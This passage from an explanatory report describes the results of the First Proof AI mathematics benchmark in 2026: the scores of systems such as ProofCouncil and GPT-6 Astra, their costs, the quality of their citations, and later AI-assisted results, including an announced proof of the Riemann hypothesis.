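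Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It is a harness, a program that calls existing models many times and has them check one another's work. Its score depends on how one treats borderline verdicts. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' paper, counts six correct answers. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives ProofCouncil six or seven and its main model, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, four or five. First Proof's later comparison with the October results implies seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT. ProofCouncil also lost one problem to technical errors. The panel that Zhao and colleagues recruited passed seven of ProofCouncil's answers but only three of ChatGPT's.

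One answer to a problem about a randomly driven equation particularly impressed the referees. It used a new approach that differed from the human solution. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three solved Richard Schwartz's problem by adapting his proof of a related theorem about paper Möbius bands, and some answers copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him. As in February, many answers explained the routine steps in great detail and the hard ones only briefly.

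For the October round, the organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks, so a system could score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra itself, queried once per problem, solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

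*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Siege, Anthropic's entry, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize solved none. It was the only entrant built on a model that anyone can download, Kimi K3, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra's. Citations had improved, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate references. Each round used different problems, so the scores do not measure progress precisely. But the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight and then to 12, so the improvement is probably not due to easier problems. The next round is due in January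 2027.

In February, the First Proof team wrote that most of its questions came from larger works whose main results were beyond the AI systems of the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists much larger results that AI has produced since. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its construction came from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained it.

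On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. Alpöge released the proof as a Lean file, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.
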